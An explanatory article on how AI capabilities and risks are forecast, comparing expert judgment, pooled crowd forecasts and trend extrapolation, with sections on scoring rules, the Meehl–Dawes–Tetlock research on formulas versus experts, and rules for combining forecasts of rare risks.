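# Judgmental versus mechanical aggregation in forecasting AI capabilities and risks

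## What are the three ways of forecasting AI, and how is a forecast scored?

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by a given date and how likely they are to cause particular kinds of harm. Forecasters do this in three main ways. In a narrative forecast, one expert or a small team weighs the evidence and publishes a scenario, an essay or a date with reasons. In a pool, many people forecast the same question separately, and a rule such as the mean or the median combines their answers into one. With an extrapolation model, someone fits a formula to past measurements and extends it to future dates.

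Reviews of the field often use more than three categories. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, covers expert surveys, crowd platforms and prediction markets, models built on computing power, trend extrapolation, and scenarios. Surveys, platforms and markets are all pools, computing-power models and trend lines are extrapolation models, and scenarios are narrative forecasts.

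The three methods reflect an older distinction between judgmental and mechanical forecasts. In a judgmental forecast, a person weighs the evidence without a fixed rule. A mechanical forecast applies a fixed rule or formula, so the same inputs always give the same output. Researchers were comparing the two long before modern AI. One long-term study, cited in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), found that experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did.

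### One question, three answers

One question forecasters faced in the spring of 2026 was how long a software task the best AI system would be able to complete, with 80% success, by the end of the year.

The question concerns a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs the benchmark and describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its hundred-odd tasks and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating task length to the agent's chance of success. The agent's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, and a 50% horizon works the same way. A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about three hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. It doesn't cover all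 three-hour work, since the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a pool of domain experts, superforecasters and members of the public. A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of high accuracy on short-term questions, mostly about world affairs. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, who became known through earlier geopolitical tournaments. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) clarifies that "superforecaster" refers to the top level of human forecasters, not to prophets.

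When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record 80% horizon stood at 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the same panel, answered 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this and other forecasts. In 2025, Todd had argued that four drivers of progress would all keep working through 2028: initial training on large bodies of data, reinforcement learning (training by reward), more computing time per answer, and better software around the models. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's early forecasts assumed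 a pace between the faster one and the old one. By the end of 2025, Todd favored the faster pace.

An extrapolation model needs a growth rate. METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023. It also found that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend. There are 255 days from 20 April to the end of the year, so a simple extrapolation gives 1.5 × 2^(255/196), or about 3.7 hours, at the slower rate and 1.5 × 2^(255/131), or about 5.8 hours, at the faster one. The lower estimate is close to the panel's medians, and the higher one is close to Todd's.

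Then, on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Starting the same calculation from that point gives about 7 hours or about 11, depending on the window. Changing the starting point and window therefore moved the answer from under 4 hours to about 11. A proper fit varies less because it uses all the data points instead of starting from the newest.

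### Collecting the evidence and combining it

For each of these answers, someone collected evidence, and then a person or a rule combined it into a number. Most confusion over whether a forecast counts as mechanical comes from treating these two steps as one.

A pool combines people's judgmental forecasts by a mechanical rule. For the 2025 AI forecasting survey by the group AI Digest, which drew 421 people, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the group's answer as the median of each forecaster's median prediction. Other pools take a mean or give more weight to people with good records. Anyone applying the same rule to the same forecasts would get the same figure, but the forecasts themselves depend on judgment. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, looked at the reasons some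 respondents gave. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, a few people forecast scores above the maximum possible. On Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks, many thought that AI companies would hesitate to report high scores for fear of scrutiny. A few impossible forecasts have little effect on a median, but taking the median doesn't correct a mistake that most of the group shares. The median forecast for Cybench was 62%, and the best score was 82%.

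The wording of a question also affects the forecasts being aggregated. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Taking the median did not remove that 69-year gap.

An extrapolation model, by contrast, produces its output mechanically, but a person chooses the data and the curve. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic fits on models released up to March 2025 and kept the exponential because it matched the data best. It did not use the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and small differences in early data can lead to very different ceilings. These reasons are sensible, but another analyst could weigh them differently. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses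 the same measurements but predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. This prediction relies on a claim about causes that cannot be derived from the fitted curve.

In a narrative forecast, one person or team does both steps by judgment and may use any evidence, including evidence without numbers. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) explains that the scenario's makers deliberately filled it with figures that readers could check later. The same group revised its forecast in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. On that basis,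 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Until then, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The team also runs a quantitative model, but its published forecasts take everything into account, so a reader who accepts METR's estimate has no formula for checking how much it should have changed the forecast.

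### Settling the question

A forecast becomes testable when its question resolves, meaning that a published outcome settles it under rules fixed beforehand. Forecasting platforms post questions, collect and pool probabilities, and score everybody once the answer is known. On Manifold, where people trade on outcomes with play money, the market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* concerns a benchmark of remote work. Its rules specify which official releases count, the cut-off date of 31 December 2026, and what happens if a new version of the benchmark replaces the old one.

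Even carefully written questions can be hard to score. AI Digest's 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its safety framework that April, so the question was never resolved. The RE-Bench question resolved at 1.13, against a median forecast of 1.1, but that figure came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if anyone had run them. Similarly, METR warns that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks as of mid-2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

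### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

Most forecasts are scored with the Brier score or the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25, and one who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Its best possible value is zero, and all other values are negative.

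Suppose two forecasters consider the same event, and one gives it 2% and the other 20%.

| Forecast | Brier if it happens | Brier if it does not | Log if it happens | Log if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 | −3.9 | −0.02 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | −1.6 | −0.22 |

Which forecast is better depends on the event's true probability. If that probability is q and the forecast is p, the average Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability. The second comes from the randomness of the event, and no forecaster can reduce it. In the long run, the forecaster closer to q therefore scores better, so the 2% forecast beats the 20% forecast only if q is below 11%, the midpoint between them. Under the log score, the threshold falls to about 8% because the 2% forecast is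 penalized much more heavily if the event happens.

Nobody observes q, only whether the event happened, which is why analysts at the forecasting platform Metaculus put "true probability" in scare quotes. If the true chance is 20%, the event fails to occur four times out of five, and each time the 2% forecaster scores better than the 20% forecaster despite being wrong by a factor of ten. A non-event is weak evidence because it is only about 1.2 times more likely if the 2% forecaster is right than if the 20% forecaster is, whereas an occurrence is ten times more likely if the 20% forecaster is right. It therefore takes about eleven non-events to support the 2% forecast as strongly as one occurrence supports the 20% forecast.

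Even a long run of questions may not show which of two forecasters is better. In a Metaculus contest in summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that this gap was small compared with the variation between questions and nowhere near statistically significant (p = 0.935).

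The Brier and log scores are both proper, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Some rules that seem natural are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability placed on the right answer. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecaster who answers 17% would average 0.72 under that rule, and one who lowers the answer to 5% would average 0.80. Under the log score, the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54.

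The two proper rules differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. A Brier score can never be worse than 1, while the log score has no floor. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 in log score if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. Metaculus prefers log scores because it aims, among other things, to forecast rare, consequential events, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a great deal. It also keeps forecasts on yes-or-no questions between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the penalty for any single miss.

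Calibration is a separate test. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 20% probability happen about one time in five, and likewise for other probabilities. A forecaster can pass this test while knowing very little. Someone who answers 30% to every question, in a set where 30% of the events occur, is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Testing calibration also takes many resolved questions. After 64 yes-or-no questions about AI had resolved, Metaculus could neither claim that its pooled forecast was perfectly calibrated nor show that it was badly calibrated.

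### Scoring a spread of numbers

Many AI questions have a numerical answer, and a good forecast spreads probability over the possible values. At one point in 2026, Manifold's traders gave a 6% chance that the best Remote Labor Index score would end the year below 10%, a 20% chance of a score of 10–20%, 24% for 20–30%, 18% for 30–40%, and so on, ending with 4% for a score of 80% or more.

One way to score a spread is to break it into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the result will fall below 10%, 20% or 30%. The traders' figures imply probabilities of 6%, 26% and 50% for these. Each question has a Brier score once the result is known, and the average over all the thresholds is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. With thresholds at every ten points, this market would score about 0.06 if the final result were 35%, and about 0.49 if it were 85%. The log score depends only on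 the probability given to the range where the result lands, here 18% or 4%, so a forecaster who put all the probability on the neighbouring range gets no credit for being close.

### Why scores from different question sets do not compare

Because of the q(1 − q) term in the Brier formula, scores depend partly on how uncertain the questions are. A forecaster who always gives the true probability averages 0.25 on questions with a 50% chance, but less than 0.05 on questions with a 5% chance. A question set full of near-certainties will therefore make even forecasters with little skill look good.

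Comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions can be misleading. A table in *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives scores from ForecastBench, a test that puts real-world yes-or-no questions to people and to language models. Superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121. The Metaculus community scored 0.207 on its 64 AI questions. These practised enthusiasts may have scored much worse than the general public only because the AI questions were harder, as Metaculus suspects, but the scores alone cannot confirm this.

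Comparing forecasters on the same questions helps account for differences in difficulty. Metaculus's peer score measures the difference between a forecaster's log score and those of everyone else who forecast the question, so a hard question lowers all of the scores being compared. The peer score also depends on who the other forecasters are, so a good score against casual users is weaker evidence of skill than the same score against professionals.

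## What did research before modern AI find when judgment met formula?

Social scientists began comparing people's predictions with those of formulas in the 1920s, and this became a research field after the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. Meehl was interested in decisions such as whether to parole a prisoner, admit an applicant to law school or send a depressed patient to hospital. Each decision requires predicting what a person will do from a file of facts about them.

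Like the comparison of AI forecasts above, Meehl's comparison separated collecting the evidence from combining it. A formula can include an interviewer's impression, and a psychologist can weigh test scores by intuition. Meehl asked whether a clinician thinking the case over or a fixed rule is better at combining the same facts to predict which of a few possible outcomes will occur. Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl limited his claim to such multiple-choice questions and thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones.

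### Parolees, freshmen and patients

The oldest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. Burgess listed 21 facts, such as age, offence and criminal record, and counted how many were favourable for each man. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count gave an answer for everyone.

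A 1943 study compared college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors also had several more tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades as accurately as the equation did, and men's grades less accurately.

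A formula can also use clinicians' own impressions. In 1941, Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. Many items were psychiatrists' subjective ratings, and Wittman set the weights by judgment. Across 343 patients, the scale put about 81% in the right outcome category, compared with about 45% for the hospital's psychiatric staff.

Meehl's book covered about 20 such studies. By Meehl's count, the formula did at least as well as the clinician in all but one, and that exception disappeared when a later critic corrected the study's statistics.

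### The meta-analysis

William Grove and four colleagues later collected every comparison they could find, and published the full analysis in 2000. They looked for studies in English since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or health and reported the accuracy of at least one human and one mechanical prediction. They excluded studies in which the two methods made predictions about different people, or in which clinicians could decline hard cases but the formula had to predict them all. They also required that both methods have the same information, or that one have everything the other had and more. No study gave the formula more information than the clinician, and most gave the clinician more.

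This left 136 studies with 617 comparisons. For each study, Grove's team took the median difference between the two methods and converted it to a common scale. They counted a study as favouring one method only if the gap was at least roughly the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. Grove and Meehl report that 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about equal and 8 favoured the clinician. In the 2000 paper, the share of studies clearly favouring formulas ranged from 33% to 47% depending on the method of analysis, and the share favouring clinicians from 6% to 16%.

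Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians did better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Clinicians' experience and training also made little difference. A second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, gave similar results. Of its 48 predictions, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician.

Formulas and experts tied about half the time, so the usual summary that formulas beat experts is a little too strong. Grove and Meehl count a tie in the formula's favour because formulas are usually cheaper. That is reasonable for a parole board with thousands of files, but less relevant to someone who needs one forecast about AI and would have to build the formula first.

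### Why crude formulas do so well

Most of these formulas had weights fitted to past data. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, examined formulas without fitted weights. He put each variable on a common scale, made sure that higher values pointed towards the outcome, and added the variables up with equal weights.

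One test used Oregon's graduate students. The formula added each student's entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college, all known at admission. The sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings faculty later gave the students, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19, though Dawes could make that comparison for only 23 of the 111 students.

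Dawes presented this alongside four other tasks. The figures are correlations between prediction and outcome.

| Task | Average judge | Formula copying the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
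| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

For the second column of figures, researchers fitted a formula to predict each judge's answers, then used the formula in the judge's place. Surprisingly, the formula was more accurate than the judge on all five tasks. One explanation is that the formula keeps the judge's usual way of weighing the evidence but drops the variation caused by mood, fatigue or the previous file.

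Dawes then compared the judges' weights with random ones. For each task, he drew 10,000 sets of random weights, keeping only the direction of each variable. On average, these did about as well as the copies of the judges, so most of the gain came from applying a sensible weighting consistently.

Under the Brier score, a consistent formula that is slightly wrong can beat an inconsistent judge who is right on average. Suppose that 30% of a group of similar cases end in the event. A judge who says 20% for half of them and 40% for the other half, for no good reason, scores 0.01 worse per case than someone who always says 30%. A rule that always says 35% scores only 0.0025 worse.

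The exact weights matter little because different weightings mostly give similar rankings. If X and Y are unrelated variables on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8. Fitted weights can even do worse than equal ones when there are few cases to learn from. Dawes suggests that 15 or 20 observations per variable are needed before fitted weights do better. With more data they often do, and Grove and Meehl found that weighted formulas did best in their collection of studies, while sums of raw scores did less well. Dawes had put the variables on a common scale before adding them, which may explain part of the difference.

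Experts still matter because someone has to decide which variables to include and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each and then rated how severe each case was. Their severity ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a regression formula based on the features they had recorded did.

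A formula can beat the experts and still predict poorly. A dean complained to Dawes that the formula's correlation of 0.4 was no improvement on the committee's 0.2, since "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and that the rest may not be predictable by anybody. The same applies to AI forecasts, where the most accurate method can still be far off.

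### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to relying on a formula alone. Suppose a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero, while the table still gives 90%. In AI forecasting, the equivalent of the broken leg might be an unreleased model that an employee has seen or a new law that halts a project.

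Meehl accepted that people can notice such things, but wanted a count of how often their exceptions are right. On a yes-or-no question, overruling a formula helps only if the formula is wrong more than half the time in the cases the judge picks out. A broken leg easily passes that test. Most hunches are weaker, and a judge who treats them all as broken legs will throw away good predictions. The meta-analysis offers indirect evidence of this, because clinicians in most of the studies had extra information and rarely outperformed the formula.

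More recent studies have looked at overrides directly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most did no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who often hired against the test's advice ended up with worse employees than managers who followed it with similar applicants.

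The successful 10% of judges make it hard to conclude that people should never override a formula. Some people know something useful, but managers and judges cannot tell from their own confidence whether they are among those people. They need a record of past overrides, which an AI forecaster who departs from a trend line once a year will take a long time to build.

Recht thinks the contest partly favored formulas from the start. If both sides have the same data, and scores are averaged over many cases, then the best possible forecast for each group of identical cases is the rate at which the event happens in that group. The ideal forecast is therefore a formula, which a human can at best equal. This is true, but it assumes that someone can estimate the rate, which is easy with data on thousands of past parolees but can't be done by calculation when there are no past cases.

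### Expert Political Judgment

For a long time, nobody had properly tested how well experts predict events such as the fate of the Soviet Union, which is quite unlike predicting a parolee's behaviour. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock began collecting predictions that could be checked, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

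The project ran for almost 20 years and gathered some 28,000 predictions. As Collins describes it in *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes. For example, a government could lose, keep or gain strength, and economic growth could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts divided ten points among the three outcomes. Tetlock scored their calibration and their discrimination, meaning how well they distinguished events that happened from those that did not.

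Most of the experts had doctorates, and they averaged 12 years of experience. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of Berkeley undergraduates, but barely better than if they had given each outcome a one-in-three chance. They were no better inside their own speciality than outside it, and more experience did not make them more accurate.

Tetlock also compared the experts with simple rules, such as predicting whatever has usually happened in similar cases or predicting that the recent past will continue. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert did slightly worse than the rules that predicted more of the same. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, reports that statistical models, which estimate how a variable depends on its own past and on other variables, beat the experts by a wide margin. If an incumbent party wins 80% of the time and a forecaster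 knows little else, it is hard to do better than predicting that the party will win, but experts tended to find reasons why the case at hand was different.

Collins also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's complaint that Tetlock treated experts too harshly. The equal-odds forecaster is indeed harder to beat than it sounds, because whoever wrote the growth question had already used a good deal of economic knowledge to choose sensible ranges. The comparison with simple extrapolation is harder to explain away, since the experts could have used the same rule.

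Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ones and doubt their own theories. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% as much as probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. Hedgehogs suit television better, so the most visible predictions may be among the less accurate ones.

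Forecasts also became less accurate the further ahead they looked. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that it was very hard for anyone to do much better than chance on questions about five years ahead, and that those who did still failed to beat simple extrapolation. In 1979, Dawes had responded to critics who suggested that formulas might lose their advantage on important, long-range outcomes. He argued that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that nobody had given a reason why formulas should get worse faster than people. Tetlock's finding is at least consistent with that argument. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 later compared its forecasters with simple algorithms on questions that included AI.

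### Crowds and models in the pandemic

Tetlock compared individual experts with fairly simple rules. COVID-19 allowed a different test, because epidemiologists published model forecasts every week and groups of volunteers could forecast the same numbers.

Bosse and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, asked researchers and volunteers to predict cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. They compared the pooled predictions with an ensemble, a combined forecast from many teams' models, using the weighted interval score, which is closely related to the CRPS and also improves as it gets lower. Two weeks ahead, the human pool's score was 11% lower than the ensemble's for cases, and so better, but 26% higher for deaths. The people were overconfident on both.

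The split makes sense because deaths follow cases after a few weeks at a fairly steady rate, which a model can learn from data. Cases depend on whether people stay at home and what governments do next, and a crowd of people reading the news may notice changes in either before they show up in the figures, as in the broken-leg example.

The advantage did not hold everywhere. In a follow-up on the United Kingdom in summer 2021, Bosse and colleagues (2023) found that the human pool and the European model ensemble performed about equally well, and that their ranking depended on details of the scoring.

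McAndrew and colleagues (2022), in *Chimeric forecasting*, tried combining the two. Between January and June 2021 they asked two crowds of generalist forecasters for predictions of American cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead, and added these to the models' forecasts. The combined ensemble was better than the models alone on cases and about the same on deaths. That is a modest gain over six months of one epidemic, but it came from adding people to models that specialists had spent a year improving. (Why combining forecasts tends to help is a matter of averaging, which the next section takes up.)

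### When formulas win, and whether AI qualifies

Formulas did best in these studies when forecasters had many similar past cases, when the relationship between the evidence and the outcome stayed stable, and when results came back quickly enough to correct mistakes. They also needed an outcome that someone could define and record. Some AI forecasting questions meet these conditions, but others fail nearly all of them.

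Benchmark scores are the AI outcomes best suited to formulas, because they are numbers, they come with rules, and many questions about them resolve within a year. But Burgess had 3,000 parolees, while a trend in AI capability may rest on a few dozen models, each built partly on lessons from the one before. By Dawes's rule of thumb, that is enough to fit one or two variables, which is one reason to prefer a plain trend line to a model with many estimated parameters.

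Stability is more doubtful. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2023 than over the whole period since 2019, so a formula fitted to the longer record would have underestimated recent growth. Recht notes that statistical rules often lose accuracy within years and that technology companies constantly retrain theirs. But drift alone doesn't favor intuition. Grove and Meehl point out that a clinician relies on a "subjective equation" built from past experience, which can also become outdated, with less chance of anyone noticing.

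Questions about the wider effects of AI do worse because their outcomes are hard to define, as the 69-year gap between the two survey answers on automation showed, and feedback is slow. A later study, *Long range subjective probability*, revisited forecasts of national borders and nuclear weapons that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Some of the questions could not be fully settled until 2022.

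There are no past cases of a catastrophe caused by AI. Dawes suggested that when nobody can measure an outcome, experts can choose the variables, agree whether each one raises or lowers the outcome, and add them up with equal weights. An index of AI danger built this way would at least be consistent. But Dawes's formulas worked because the experts were right about the direction of each variable's effect, which he could confirm by checking the sums against students' grades and patients' diagnoses. Nobody can yet check an index of AI danger that way.

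## How are many forecasts combined, and does the rule matter?

Adding volunteers' forecasts to epidemiologists' models improved predictions of COVID-19 cases. Researchers in many fields have found that a combination of forecasts tends to beat a typical single forecast. Part of the reason is arithmetic that holds for any set of numbers.

Call the mean of the forecasts m and the outcome y. A forecaster who answers x misses by x − y, which is the sum of two distances: x − m, from the forecast to the group's mean, and m − y, from the mean to the outcome. Squaring that sum gives (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − y) + (m − y)². Averaged over all the forecasters, the middle term disappears, because distances from a mean always add up to zero. Moving one term across leaves:

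squared error of the mean = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three people forecast 40, 60 and 80 for a benchmark score, and the result is 70. Their mean is 60, with a squared error of 100. The individual squared errors are 900, 100 and 100, which average 367, and the variance of the forecasts is 267. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 100, the squared error of the mean.

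Now suppose three people forecast 10, 15 and 20, and the result is 50. The mean forecast of 15 has a squared error of 1,225. Their individual squared errors average 1,242, and the variance of their forecasts is only 17, so pooling gains almost nothing. All three were too low by a similar amount, and no average of their forecasts could exceed 20.

Variance is never negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the forecasters' average squared error. The same holds for Brier scores, which are squared errors too. The mean can still do worse than the best forecaster, as in the second example, where the person who said 20 came closest. More disagreement also doesn't always make the mean more accurate. If a fourth person joins the first group and forecasts 160, the variance rises from 267 to 2,075, but the average squared error rises by more, so the squared error of the mean goes from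 100 to 225.

Averaging therefore removes unrelated errors but not shared ones. If 100 forecasters each typically miss by 20 points, and their misses are unrelated and centred on the truth, their mean will typically miss by 2. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the mean will typically miss by 11, and adding a million more forecasters would barely reduce that. A shared error of this kind pulled down the Cybench median described earlier.

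### Pooling a rare risk

The choice of rule matters most when forecasters disagree about something unlikely, such as when five people put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%.

The mean adds up the five forecasts and divides by five. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts, here one at each end, and averages the rest. The median takes the middle forecast. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability into odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.25. It then multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

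| Rule | The five forecasts | If the lowest were 0.001% | If the highest were 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.2% | 17.2% | 23.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.4% | 1.8% | 6.1% |

One person's 60% forecast contributes 12 of the mean's 17.2 points, so the mean would be at least 12% even if the other four people ruled the disaster out. This makes sense if one of the five is right and nobody knows which, since each then has a one-in-five chance of being right. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the mean for a case like this, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the person asking cannot tell which to trust. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The argument's appeal is clearer when the forecasts are further apart. If one engineer gives a bridge a 50%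 chance of collapsing today and another gives it one in a million, the geometric mean of odds is 0.1%, but few people would trust that figure enough to drive across.

The geometric mean of odds suits cases where every forecaster has seen some of the evidence and an extreme answer may reflect strong evidence. Moving from 1% to 0.1% counts for as much as moving from 50% to 91%, because both change the odds about tenfold. The rule also gives the same result whether forecasters update on news before pooling or somebody updates the pool afterwards. If a report doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds double either way. The average of the probabilities does not have this property. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, built their pooling formula on the logarithm of the odds, and averaging those logarithms is the same as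 taking the geometric mean. The drawback is that one careless answer near zero can greatly lower the pooled forecast, and an answer of exactly zero makes it zero.

The median protects against careless answers because it ignores how extreme the other forecasts are. It works well if errors fall equally on either side of the middle. But it also discards whatever the person who said 0.1% or 60% may have known. Metaculus's standard community forecast is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and the panel and survey results on AI quoted earlier are also medians.

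The trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that a single set of forecasts gives no principled way to choose how much to trim.

The choice of rule matters less on everyday questions. When the forecasts are between 10% and 90%, the mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by no more than three percentage points. Published estimates of AI catastrophe (covered in a later section) vary about as widely as the five forecasts above. A government that spent in proportion to the risk would spend about four times as much if it used the mean instead of the geometric mean of odds.

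### Why a pool can be too cautious

Many forecasters extremise their pools, which means moving the pooled probability away from 50%. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, a pool of 70% becomes 78% and a pool of 30% becomes 22%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why moving a combined forecast away from 50% can help. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. A forecaster whose considered view is 95% can err upwards by at most five points but downwards by far more, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. This doesn't affect the median or, arguably, the geometric mean of odds.

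The other reason affects all three rules. Each forecaster knows they have seen only part of the evidence and sensibly stays cautious. The group has seen more of the evidence between them, but averaging their cautious answers still gives a cautious answer.

The right amount of extremising depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which may not be clear from their forecasts alone. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example. A basket holds one fair coin and one coin with two heads. Somebody draws a coin at random, flips it, and gets heads, so the chance that it is the two-headed coin is now 2/3. If two forecasters both saw that flip, each will say 2/3, and the right pooled answer is also 2/3. If they instead saw different flips of the drawn coin, and both flips came up heads, each will still say 2/3, but the right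 pooled answer is 4/5. Anyone who sees only the two forecasts cannot tell which case applies.

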